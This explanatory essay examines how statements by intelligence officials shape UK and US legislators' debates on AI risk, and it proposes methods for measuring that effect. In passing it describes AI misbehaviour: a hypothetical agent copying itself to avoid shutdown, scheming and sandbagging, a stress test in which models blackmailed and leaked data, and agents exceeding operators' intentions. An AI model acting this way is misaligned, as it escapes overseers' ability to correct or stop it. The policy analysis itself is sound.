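# How security agency statements shape the way legislators talk about autonomous AI risk

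## Security officials, legislators and two kinds of AI threat

Members of the UK Parliament and the US Congress quote intelligence and security officials when they debate artificial intelligence (AI). They may quote an MI5 speech in a question to a minister, or cite a US threat assessment to support a bill. Much of what these officials talk about is harm that people do with AI, whether for a hostile state, a terrorist group or a criminal gang. AI researchers also worry about systems that escape human control without a hostile actor directing them. Some writers on AI policy argue that national-security language draws attention away from this second risk. If they are right, legislators who quote intelligence chiefs on AI will tend to talk about Russia or China, and the resulting laws will guard against those countries but not against uncontrolled AI. There are reasons to doubt this argument,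 though, including some from the intelligence chiefs' own speeches.

### The officials and where they speak

Here, "security official" means a serving head or spokesperson of an intelligence, domestic security or government cyber-defence agency. In Britain, MI5 deals with threats inside the country, MI6 gathers intelligence abroad, and GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) does electronic and cyber intelligence. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the intelligence community, which includes the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the intelligence side of the FBI.

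The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It does not belong on this list because it does not collect intelligence or run covert agents. According to the House of Lords Library, the research service for peers, one AISI team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for example by having people audit behaviour that an automated monitor has flagged. Another team funds research into making systems do what people intend. A legislator who cites AISI's test results is therefore citing a technical body, though the word "security" in its name makes it easy to mistake for a security agency.

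The heads of Britain's security agencies mostly make their public statements in speeches. *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), on MI5's website, describes the director general's yearly speech to an invited audience as an "annual public update" on the threats the country faces. The director of GCHQ also gives an annual lecture, and the chief of MI6 gives public speeches, such as the *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of MI6, 15 December 2025*. The head of the NCSC has given the annual security lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank.

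American officials appear before the legislature in person because the law requires it. On 18 March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence (DNI), presented the Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. In this public report, US intelligence agencies set out the main threats to the country each year. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026) she told senators that she was conveying the intelligence community's assessment, not her personal views. The directors of the CIA, FBI, DIA and NSA sat with her. She presented the assessment to the House intelligence committee the next day, as *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026) records. Other committees also hold threat hearings.

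A peer who quotes MI5 picks a passage from a speech in which the director general chose every subject, whereas a senator can ask the DNI about China and then quote the answer. In the American case, some of the framing may therefore start with the legislator. Some may also start with the President, since Gabbard also said that the assessment followed the order of priorities in his National Security Strategy.

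Legislators have reason to quote security officials because most of them cannot see the evidence that the agencies hold. In Westminster, the nine parliamentarians on the Intelligence and Security Committee have regular access to secret material, and in Congress the two intelligence committees get the fullest briefings. Everyone else works mainly from what the agencies choose to publish. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, points out that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic programmes, and can use both powers to control how others describe a threat. For a backbencher, an agency chief's public statements are the closest available substitute for the secret evidence, and an opponent without clearance will struggle to rebut them. This explanation is inferred from the agencies' powers, as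 direct evidence about legislators' motives is hard to find.

The inference is weaker for AI than for, say, Russian submarines. Companies, universities and AISI publish much of what is known about uncontrolled AI, and members of Parliament can read it. *High vs. Low AGI* makes a related point, that openly published research and open-source software are harder to turn into a security matter. So when the head of MI5 warns about AI systems escaping oversight, he probably adds more authority than information.

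### Harm by people and loss of control

Hostile-actor framing presents AI risk as harm done by people who misuse AI. For example, Gabbard told senators that in August 2025 attackers used an AI tool to steal data and extort money from government bodies, health care and emergency services in several countries, and from religious institutions. People chose the victims and wanted the money, and the AI helped them work faster. The obvious remedies are the usual ones for crime and espionage: catching the culprits, hardening the networks, and getting AI companies to refuse such customers.

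British officials often say similar things. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to be using AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, called AI "an unstoppable force" in her 2026 lecture. SecurityWeek's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI 'an Unstoppable Force' and Warns About Russia* reports that the lecture was largely about Russia, with China as the technological rival to stay ahead of.

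Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. For example, a company might put an AI agent in charge of its servers and tell it to keep the service running whatever happens. When engineers try to switch the agent off for repairs, it copies itself to machines they cannot reach and keeps running, because a shutdown would interrupt the service. The incident involves no attacker whom the authorities could arrest.

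The Lords Library, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising the system. Its decisions may be too fast or too opaque to follow, staff may trust it too much, or a firm may feel it has no choice but to automate because its competitors already have. In the active kind, the system works against human control. Somebody may have designed it to do so, either to cause harm or to protect the system from interference, or it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

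Misalignment can begin with a badly specified goal, as with the server agent, whose instructions did not say that engineers must be able to turn it off. In some cases it could lead to what researchers call scheming, where a system pursues its goal by evading the people who oversee it. The system might lie, hide information or sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly in a test to conceal what it can do. The Library's example comes from a stress test in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside an imaginary company. Some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.

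That test illustrates misalignment well but loss of control poorly, since the company did not exist and the researchers could end the exercise whenever they liked. People can also lose control of a system that is not misaligned. A bank whose staff have stopped checking an automated lending system has lost some control of it, even if the system does exactly what its designers wanted. The distinction matters when reading a debate, because a peer can speak at length about AI escaping human oversight without discussing misalignment.

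Experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. The Library's briefing for a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 reported that experts agreed the AI systems of the time could not undermine human control. It also quoted AISI's December 2025 finding that some of the capabilities needed to do so were improving.

Governments have distinguished between the two dangers since at least 2023, when the UK, the US, China and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which referred to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Congress had heard about both by 2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and experts. Its American examples include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 warning to a Senate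 committee about "loss of control" by an AI with a badly specified goal, and a 2024 framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King. The passage quoted from the framework is about misuse by foreign adversaries, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors". Wasil and Durgin picked the statements by hand and say that they did not aim to be systematic, so the collection can't show how common each concern was. It does show that senators were framing extreme AI risk around bad actors well before the debates of 2025 and 2026.

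The two threats can also overlap. For example, a foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. The service could then remove the safeguards and release the model as a hacking agent on another country's networks, where it spreads further than planned and keeps running after the service orders it to stop. This episode involves both a hostile actor and a loss of control. All of it falls under "autonomous AI risk", the risk of harm from AI systems that act with little or no human direction, whether or not anyone means harm. A legislator describing it could stress the theft or the runaway agent, and would probably have different laws in mind in each case.

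Security officials themselves discuss both kinds of threat. In his October 2026 speech, Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, described attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance and said that the greatest worry about misuse was terrorists developing bioweapons. As summarized in Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he then discussed AI as a risk in itself. Gabbard's testimony also included a sentence on keeping humans in control of machines.

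Security officials sometimes discourage legislators from suspecting a foreign enemy. In November 2026, a series of technology failures hit Microsoft products, air traffic, banks and the NSA, and members of both parties feared that a foreign power was responsible. Jay Clayton, by then the DNI, told the House Homeland Security Committee that it was "not an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor". Matishak (2026) reported in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that Clayton and his colleagues pointed to emerging AI capabilities, ageing infrastructure and a surge of software patching. The failures were not a case of AI escaping control either.

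### Securitisation theory

The standard account of how an issue becomes a security matter comes from *Security* by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), a founding text of the Copenhagen School of international relations. They treat security as a type of politics that can cover almost any subject, including the economy and the environment as well as armies. Securitisation is the process by which a public issue comes to count as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, meaning steps that normal politics would not permit, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules. A speaker claims that something endangers the survival of a thing people value, usually the state, and asks for such measures. The issue is securitised only if an audience accepts this. Without that acceptance, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

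The idea draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some utterances do things as well as describe them. Saying "I promise", for example, is making a promise. Ole Wæver thought that a state representative who says "security" is similarly claiming a right to use whatever means are necessary. An attempt to make something a security issue can succeed or fail whether or not the threat is real.

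Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list conditions that make securitization more likely to succeed, which Stritzel (2007) sets out in *Towards a Theory of Securitization* before criticizing the theory. The speech has to follow what they call the grammar of security, a rhetoric of survival, urgency and priority over everything else. The speaker needs a position of authority in the eyes of the audience. And some threats have features that make them easier to present than others.

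A spy chief's authority to speak about AI threats is hardly in doubt, since the heads of MI5 and the NSA are about as close as anyone gets to what securitisation theorists call "generally accepted voices of security". Whether the chief uses the grammar of security depends on the speech. In 2025 McCallum told his audience he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and asked for careful thought about autonomous AI rather than emergency powers, which on a strict reading barely counts as a securitising move. The type of threat also matters, and a hostile state with a record of hacking seems much easier to present as one than software with no motive. Buzan and Wæver later argued that states work better than humanity as the thing to defend, perhaps because a state faces a more clearly defined "other". The theory therefore predicts that legislators will accept a spy chief's warning most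 readily, and tolerate the most drastic measures, when the chief names an enemy.

That is not settled even within the theory. The definition does not require a human enemy, and *High vs. Low AGI* argues that people put up little resistance to an abstract threat because they have no direct experience to set against it. An AI that nobody can switch off is among the most abstract threats, so this argument supports the opposite conclusion.

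*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) comes closest to a direct test on AI. It tags passages in twenty-five American texts from government, technical organisations and the press with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counts them. It finds two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Threat-based texts name an antagonist and urge exceptional measures, while risk-based texts describe conditions that could lead to harm and recommend precautions, often without any antagonist. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of its codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%.

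This large gap fits the idea that security bodies focus on enemies while other departments focus on rules. But the commission was not an intelligence agency, and no spy chief spoke for it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also note that the threat-based documents came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's, so party may explain some of the apparent difference between institutions. Their counts also cover only what the speakers said, not how legislators responded.

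Stritzel argues that the theory's idea of the audience is too vague, because it is often unclear which audience matters and exactly when a speaker has persuaded it. With AI, the audience might be Parliament, the cabinet, the voters or the companies. Quoting someone also doesn't mean accepting their framing. A peer may quote MI5 to embarrass a minister who has promised a bill and not produced one. Stritzel wants researchers to pay more attention to the setting that gives a speaker authority. On that view, the same sentence about AI could have quite different effects in the House of Lords and in a Senate committee preoccupied with China.

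### Three claims and a rival

A citation, for these purposes, is a passage in the legislative record that names a security official or agency, or quotes its words, in support of a point about AI. The suspicion about citations then comes down to three claims that the record could bear out or contradict:

1. Citations raise the share of AI-risk talk that is about hostile actors.
2. Citations lower the share that is about misalignment.
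3. The measures that pass follow the framing, so that they target adversaries and leave uncontrolled AI largely alone.

One claim can be true while another is false. Legislators also talk about jobs, copyright and children's safety, so talk of hostile actors could grow at the expense of those subjects while talk of misalignment stays the same. Misalignment is also a narrow category, for the reason given above, so a fair test of the claim about it has to measure talk of loss of control more broadly.

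The case for expecting misalignment to lose out rests partly on history. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century efforts to deal with threats to all humanity fell short because the language of national security prevailed over the language of common survival. The essay criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which presents advanced AI as a contest between the free world and China. Leicht is less fatalistic in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, where he denies that AI's move into national security is inevitable and says he thinks people should stop treating it that way.

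*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation, because choices with several reasonable answers become questions of national survival. This fits poorly with the Copenhagen School, which expects security talk to license more state action. Both can be true if the extra action targets foreigners, for instance through export controls, while domestic developers face less regulation. The claim about measures predicts this combination.

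It will be hard to test, because a law aimed at an enemy can also restrain uncontrolled AI by accident. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government making AI companies protect their model weights so that China cannot copy them. The rule also keeps dangerous models from spreading and may make AI progress less likely to accelerate out of control. They compare it with the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was meant to limit proliferation to adversaries and also lowered the risk of biological attack for everyone.

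The rival prediction is that a security official's authority makes loss of control respectable to discuss. A legislator who raises the prospect of AI escaping human control risks sounding like a science-fiction fan, and being able to cite the head of MI5 removes, or at least reduces, that risk. Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted McCallum's warning about systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his question for the Lords debate of January 2026.

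A peer retiring from the Lords wrote in a commentary for RUSI that the development of superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at virtually all intellectual tasks, is a threat on the scale of nuclear war, and that such systems would compromise Britain's sovereignty and national security. This is evidence that legislators can discuss uncontrolled AI in the language of national security. But the peer cites AI scientists and company chiefs in that passage, so it is only weak evidence that statements by intelligence chiefs influence whether legislators do so.

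If the rival explanation is right, citations should coincide with more talk of loss of control, some of it from members who had not raised the subject before. The explanation could also be only partly right, if legislators use MI5's authority to get uncontrolled AI onto the agenda but then vote for measures that only make sense against a human enemy.

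## How to measure the effect in legislative records

The three claims are about shares of the debate, so striking quotations cannot settle them. A researcher has to count the passages in the record that discuss AI risk, work out how many of those are about hostile actors and how many are about loss of control, and check whether the proportions change after a security official speaks. There appears to be no published count of how often security officials are cited in AI debates in either Parliament or Congress, though there are counts of some related things.

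### Existing counts

According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. The total includes every mention, so a remark about AI in farming counts as much as one about AI causing human extinction.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Between 2017 and 2025, national security and defence drew 74 witnesses, more than any subject except general AI governance. But few witnesses at AI hearings are now officials of any sort. The government's share of all witnesses fell from 35% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 10% in the one that began in 2025, while industry's share rose from 13% to 37%. The figures don't show what anyone said about risk.

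*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is the nearest thing to a count of AI-risk talk in Congress. It used one language model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them for concern about existential risk, focus on China, and how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. About 20 members took AGI seriously, and for 151 the search found no substantial quotations about AI. Most of the others had China in mind when they talked about AI. The post reports that a spot check found the scores reasonable but noisy. The scores describe members at one point in time, so they can't show whether anyone changed emphasis after hearing from a security official.

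Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 Westminster lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. However, a member can back the campaign without ever raising the subject in the chamber.

### A model from employment policy

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, September 2026) shows how to do this kind of research at scale. The study is about AI and employment, so its results provide little evidence about the heads of security agencies, but its method applies well here.

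One study covered 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the British and American ones, from January 2023 to April 2026. A search using a multilingual list of AI terms found 19,411 candidates. The list was deliberately broad, because a later step could remove irrelevant speeches but couldn't recover missed ones. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the candidates and identified 5,317 that connected AI to work.

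The model also labelled up to two diagnostic frames and two response frames in each speech. In a diagnostic frame, the speaker presents AI as a threat to workers or as an opportunity. In a response frame, the speaker calls for regulating or restricting AI, investing in it and speeding its adoption, training people, or compensating those who lose out. This distinction would matter just as much in a study of security, since two senators can both fear Chinese hackers while one wants export controls and the other wants rules for American laboratories.

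AI speeches rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Investment and adoption made up 55.2% of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Where the diagnosis was clear, about nine in ten radical-left speeches presented AI as a threat, while liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80–86% of theirs. Speeches that diagnosed a threat leaned strongly towards regulation.

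That last result partly supports the idea that the measures people ask for follow their framing, though Chueri and Törnberg did not look at which measures passed. They also found governing parties somewhat keener on AI than opposition parties. A study of security citations would have to allow for this difference, because ministers and backbenchers may quote MI5 at different rates and for different reasons.

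Researchers could not study security by simply relabeling the paper's speeches, because the paper used only full sittings of lower or single chambers. That leaves out the House of Lords, the US Senate and all committee hearings, so the data would miss Gabbard's testimony and Lord Fairfax's quotation of McCallum.

### Choosing the records

A study of security citations needs at least four kinds of record: Hansard, the official report of UK Parliament debates; the Congressional Record, which covers the House and Senate floors; committee hearing transcripts; and written questions with their answers.

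The Congressional Record includes text that members submit without reading it aloud, and it prints different members' speeches on the same page. On one page from 25 February (Congressional Record, 2026), Bernie Sanders begins a speech on AI directly below the end of another senator's attack on immigration enforcement. Searching by page would mix the two, so researchers should split the text by speaker first.

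Hearing transcripts can appear months late. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026) covers a hearing held on 10 September 2025 but is stamped February 2026. A study that stopped collecting transcripts in December 2026 would probably miss many of that autumn's hearings. According to *Hearings*, an online tracker, some committee meetings never reach the Congress.gov data feed. Informal meetings are even easier to miss. A search of formal hearings might not find the April roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, where members of a House subcommittee discussed their fears about AI.

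Written questions belong in a separate count. One energetic MP can table dozens of them, and civil servants usually draft the replies.

### Finding AI passages and citations

Search terms cause more trouble than one might expect. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, which studies British debates, stresses that such work involves many decisions about filtering and sampling, and that nobody can know beforehand which techniques will help.

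"Superintelligence" has become a less reliable marker of talk about loss of control since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs executive departments and agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The industry already used the term for technology that does not yet exist, as Tuquero (2026) explains in *Trump renamed AI to ‘super intelligence.’ What is it?*. Legislators have mostly ignored the change. EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis in which one in 12 sampled posts used the new term. But the American intelligence agencies belong to the executive branch, so a senator who quotes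 one of them may now say "super intelligence" while talking about an ordinary chatbot. The search should include the term, but coders should not treat it as evidence that a legislator is discussing loss of control.

The next decision is how much text to count as one passage. *Meeting the Coming Wave* labels whole speeches. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings, uses statements. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) gives a language model single sentences from parliamentary speeches. For citations, a paragraph, or a few paragraphs on one point, is a reasonable compromise. A single sentence is too short because a peer may name MI5 in one sentence and describe the danger in the next, and a whole speech is too long because the peer may have moved on to another subject,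 such as copyright, by the end.

Researchers can find citations by searching for the names of officials and agencies, and for phrases such as "the security services". Searching for an official's exact words is less reliable. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a copy of the Hansard text, Lord Fairfax's quotation from McCallum has an ellipsis in the middle, so a search for the full sentence would not find it.

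### Coding each passage

Coders then answer three questions about every passage on AI risk:

| Question | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | Hostile actor (yes or no); loss of control (yes or no), with an extra mark for misalignment; other harm; unclear |
| How does the speaker use the official? | Support; rebuttal; passing mention; no official mentioned |
| What policy does the speaker ask for? | Action against adversaries, such as export controls; duties on AI developers, such as testing or shutdown powers; an international agreement; research; none |

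Only a supporting mention counts as a citation as defined earlier, but the others are still worth recording. If members mostly mentioned the NSA to disagree with it, a simple search for its name would be misleading.

The threat code should depend on how the harm comes about, not on the words used. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written question about how the science department defines AI loss of control appears under the heading "National Security". The word "autonomous" doesn't reliably indicate loss of control either, since criminals can launch an autonomous cyberattack that does exactly what they want. Rough (2026) quotes the UK government's distinction between deliberate and accidental harms in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. That distinction doesn't isolate loss of control, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice does accidental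 harm even though nobody has lost control of it.

AISI should have its own code because it is not an intelligence agency, so a mention of it is not a security citation. In February 2026, for example, Baroness Berger asked the government when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong mentioned experts who thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and added that AISI helps the government assess serious AI risk (Parallel Parliament, 2026). With a separate code, a researcher can test whether legislators talk differently when they cite AISI than when they cite MI5. The same three uses apply to AISI citations. An example of rebuttal is Labour MP Anneliese Dodds's objection that AISI's pre-release analysis of models had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, as reported by Westminster Brief.

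Coders should classify a former official's statement by the office the official held when making it. Gabbard was Director of National Intelligence when she testified in March 2026, so a senator who quotes that testimony after her departure is still citing a security official. Quotations from any interview she gives after leaving office go under a separate code for former officials. A retired agency head who sits in the Lords and speaks from experience isn't citing anyone, though coders should note the speaker's background.

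Unattributed echoes are harder to identify. The House of Lords Library briefing cites "some experts" for the view that future autonomous systems "could evade human oversight and control", which is very close to McCallum's wording. The phrase may have come from MI5, but it is also a natural way to describe the problem. One workable rule is to mark a passage as an echo only if it shares at least five consecutive words with the official's statement, comes after it, and has no obvious earlier source. The main count should still exclude echoes, and the researcher can add them later to see if the result changes. Staff and software also spread phrases. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker analysed the whole Congressional Record and found that members and their staff had widely adopted AI for writing, so two members who use the same odd phrase may have got it from the same chatbot.

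Coders should mark "yes" for each threat when a speech mixes both, as with the earlier example of a stolen model that then escapes the thieves. If they had to choose a main threat, one kind of talk would appear to displace the other even when a speaker discussed both fully. But naming a hostile state does not make a passage mixed. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Jill Tokuda once asked a witness whether "authoritarian states like China or Russia may lose control over their own advanced systems". The harm she describes comes from loss of control, not misuse, so her question should count as loss of control only, perhaps with a note that she named rival states.

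### Checking the labels

Rules like these leave room for judgement, so two people should code the same sample without consulting each other. The percentage of passages on which they agree is a poor test when a category is rare, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

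Suppose two coders read 200 passages. Both find loss of control in 30, and both find none in 150. They disagree on the other 20, and each coder says "yes" to 10 of those. Observed agreement is 180 out of 200, or 0.90. Each coder said "yes" 20% of the time, so by chance they would both say "yes" in 4% of cases and both say "no" in 64%, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers often call anything above 0.6 substantial, but that threshold is only a convention.

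If the human coders agree well enough, a language model can label the remaining thousands of passages, and the researcher checks a sample of its labels against human ones. Chueri and Törnberg did this with 538 speeches. The model's labels for whether a speech was about AI and work matched the lead human coder's 97.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.947. Precision, the share of speeches the model picked out that the human also picked, was 96.9%. Recall, the share of the human's picks that the model also picked out, was 95.7%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.89 for the diagnostic frames and 0.88 for the responses.

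A second person checked 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, and kappa for relevance fell to 0.679 on these. Both kappas appear to compare a person with the model, so they don't measure how well two people would agree on the hard cases. A study of security citations should also report agreement between two people, because mixed speeches and echoes would make up much of its difficult material.

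A model, or a tired human, may label a passage as being about spies just because it mentions "MI5". The labels would then show that citations go with hostile-actor framing even if they don't. Chueri and Törnberg hid each speaker's party and their own hypotheses from the model. Here the researcher should also blank out the official's name while the coder judges the threat, and check the error rate separately for passages with and without citations.

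### Why a raw count cannot prove influence

If 60% of the passages with a citation were about hostile actors, compared with 30% of other AI-risk passages (both numbers are invented), the difference could mean that officials lead legislators to focus on hostile actors. It could equally mean that a member who has already decided to talk about Chinese hackers looks for an official who has talked about them.

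Someone other than the legislator may also have chosen the quotation. Lord Fairfax thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech, and an MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for their help (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Neither acknowledgement shows who found which quotation. But if campaigners supply MI5's words to members they have already persuaded, the number of citations measures the campaigners' work as much as MI5's influence. If McCallum had said nothing, the same members might have given the same speeches and quoted a Nobel laureate instead.

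### Comparing two legislatures

A better approach is to look at the same legislature before and after an official's statement, and to subtract the change over the same period in a control legislature that the statement did not reach. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

A is the share of AI-risk passages that discuss loss of control in the chamber that heard the statement, and B is the same share in the control. In another invented example, A rises from 10% to 25% while B rises from 8% to 14%. The estimate is (25 − 10) − (14 − 8) = 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points. A positive estimate would favour the rival explanation, that officials make loss of control respectable to discuss. If officials displace the subject instead, the estimate should be negative. To test the claim about hostile actors, the researcher repeats the calculation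 with the share of AI-risk passages that discuss them.

The subtraction assumes that without the statement A would also have risen by 6 points. Nobody can observe that, but it is more believable if the figures for the two chambers rose and fell together in earlier months. A suitable control is also hard to find. The Commons cannot be the control for the Lords, because MPs hear MI5's speeches too. Canada and Australia have similar parliaments, but their agencies work closely with Britain's and may issue similar warnings.

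The 9-point estimate is very uncertain if the samples are small. If the first chamber had only 20 AI-risk passages in each period, a rise from 10% to 25% would be a rise from two passages to five, and a single peer could account for all three extra passages. With 100 passages in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 22 points, so the true effect could be zero. With 1,000 in each, it narrows to between 5 and 13. Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula treats passages as independent, and speakers in the same debate respond to one another. More passages also wouldn't fix the problem of having only two chambers, either of which may have changed for other reasons.

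Those reasons include other events at about the same time. The subtraction removes an event's effect only if the event affected both chambers equally; otherwise the difference ends up in the estimate. McCallum's speech of October 2026, for example, came between several such events. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons on 7 September about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. The Commons Library published its briefing on AI safety the day before McCallum spoke. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it, as PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) reports. Any of these could have prompted MPs to talk about loss of control.

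Congress would not be a clean control for that speech either. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) describes growing concern about developers losing control of frontier models after recent cyber incidents. If members of Congress reacted to such incidents less strongly or sooner than MPs did, the estimate of MI5's effect would wrongly include that difference.

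A researcher can reduce this problem by using several control legislatures and by comparing only the few weeks on either side of a speech, though the shorter window makes the sample smaller. The researcher can also repeat the calculation for dates on which no official spoke. If those dates also produce 9-point "effects", the original estimate is little evidence of a real effect. Experiments on source cues (information about who said something) avoid the problem by varying the source at random, which a researcher can't do with speeches already recorded in Hansard.

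## MI5's 2025 warning in the House of Lords

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave the agency's annual threat update at Thames House on 16 October 2025. By the end of January 2026, peers and ministers in the House of Lords had cited the speech nine times to support a point about AI. All nine citations concerned AI systems that escape human control, and only two also mentioned people who misuse AI. Quoting an intelligence chief did not lead these speakers to focus on hostile states. But the citations were far from independent of one another, and some of the peers who made them were working with a campaign group.

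### What McCallum said

McCallum spent most of the speech on terrorism and on Russia, Iran and China. He raised AI near the end, as "one last risk", and spent just under 300 words on it in MI5's text of the speech (MI5, 2025). He began with two sentences on misuse. He said would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. He then described how MI5 itself uses AI to search images for guns and suspects' messages for phrases that reveal an assassination plot.

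MI5's director general turned to uncontrolled AI only after this, saying MI5 also had to think about future dangers from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He mentioned the danger of hype and scaremongering, ruled out Hollywood scenarios and called himself, on the whole, a tech optimist. AI might never "mean" any harm, he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He said people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking now about what defending the country might involve in future.

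He did not mention superintelligence or human extinction, describe any incident in which a system had escaped control, or make any request of Parliament. Peers later linked all of these to his warning.

Still, peers who quoted only the part about control had chosen a passage that McCallum covered at some length. He gave it about 130 words, compared with 28 for terrorists and states. Journalists had noticed it too. The Independent (2025) opened its report by saying that British spies had begun work on the risk from rogue AI.

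### From the speech to the debate

Within a week of the speech, on 22 October, a peer sent a written question to the Home Office, the department responsible for MI5. It asked what the department made of McCallum's remarks on autonomous AI and what it was doing about such threats. Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, replied on 5 November that, as McCallum had noted, AI strengthens national security but "its misuse or loss of control poses serious risks". This is a fair summary of the speech's AI passage, and the only one of the nine citations to cover both of the passage's warnings. The minister raised misuse himself, as the peer had asked only about autonomous systems.

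In his answer, published on Parallel Parliament, Hanson also said that the Home Office was working with the intelligence agencies and technical bodies to assess threats and shape policy. He said this included keeping AI systems in line with human values and their operators' intentions, to reduce "misalignment risks". A question that cited MI5 therefore led a minister to discuss misalignment, the subject that security talk is supposed to push out. He then moved on to AI for defence, cybersecurity standards and an agreement with the United States, and finished with American investment in British AI infrastructure.

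Other peers asked about AI and national security that autumn without citing MI5. Baroness Eaton asked whether the government had assessed the risk from superintelligent systems. The science department's answer of 7 November, also on Parallel Parliament, described AISI's work on chemical and biological weapons, then on crimes such as fraud, and finally on loss of control. A minister had therefore mentioned loss of control in reply to a question that did not cite McCallum. Another question was about the powers ministers were considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. The reply of 12 November, on the same site, began with the same stock wording as the answer to Eaton and then pointed to existing regulation.

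On 9 December, an MP's written question in the House of Commons repeated his phrase word for word without naming him, and asked about mitigating the risks he had described, according to Parallel Parliament. The question counts as an echo under the five-word rule described earlier, but not as a citation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in the science department, answered that models could behave in unintended ways and that this could lead to loss of control. Narayan's wording was very close to that of a report AISI published the same month, rather than to MI5's. He used it again in March, in reply to an MP who had asked how the government defined loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament.

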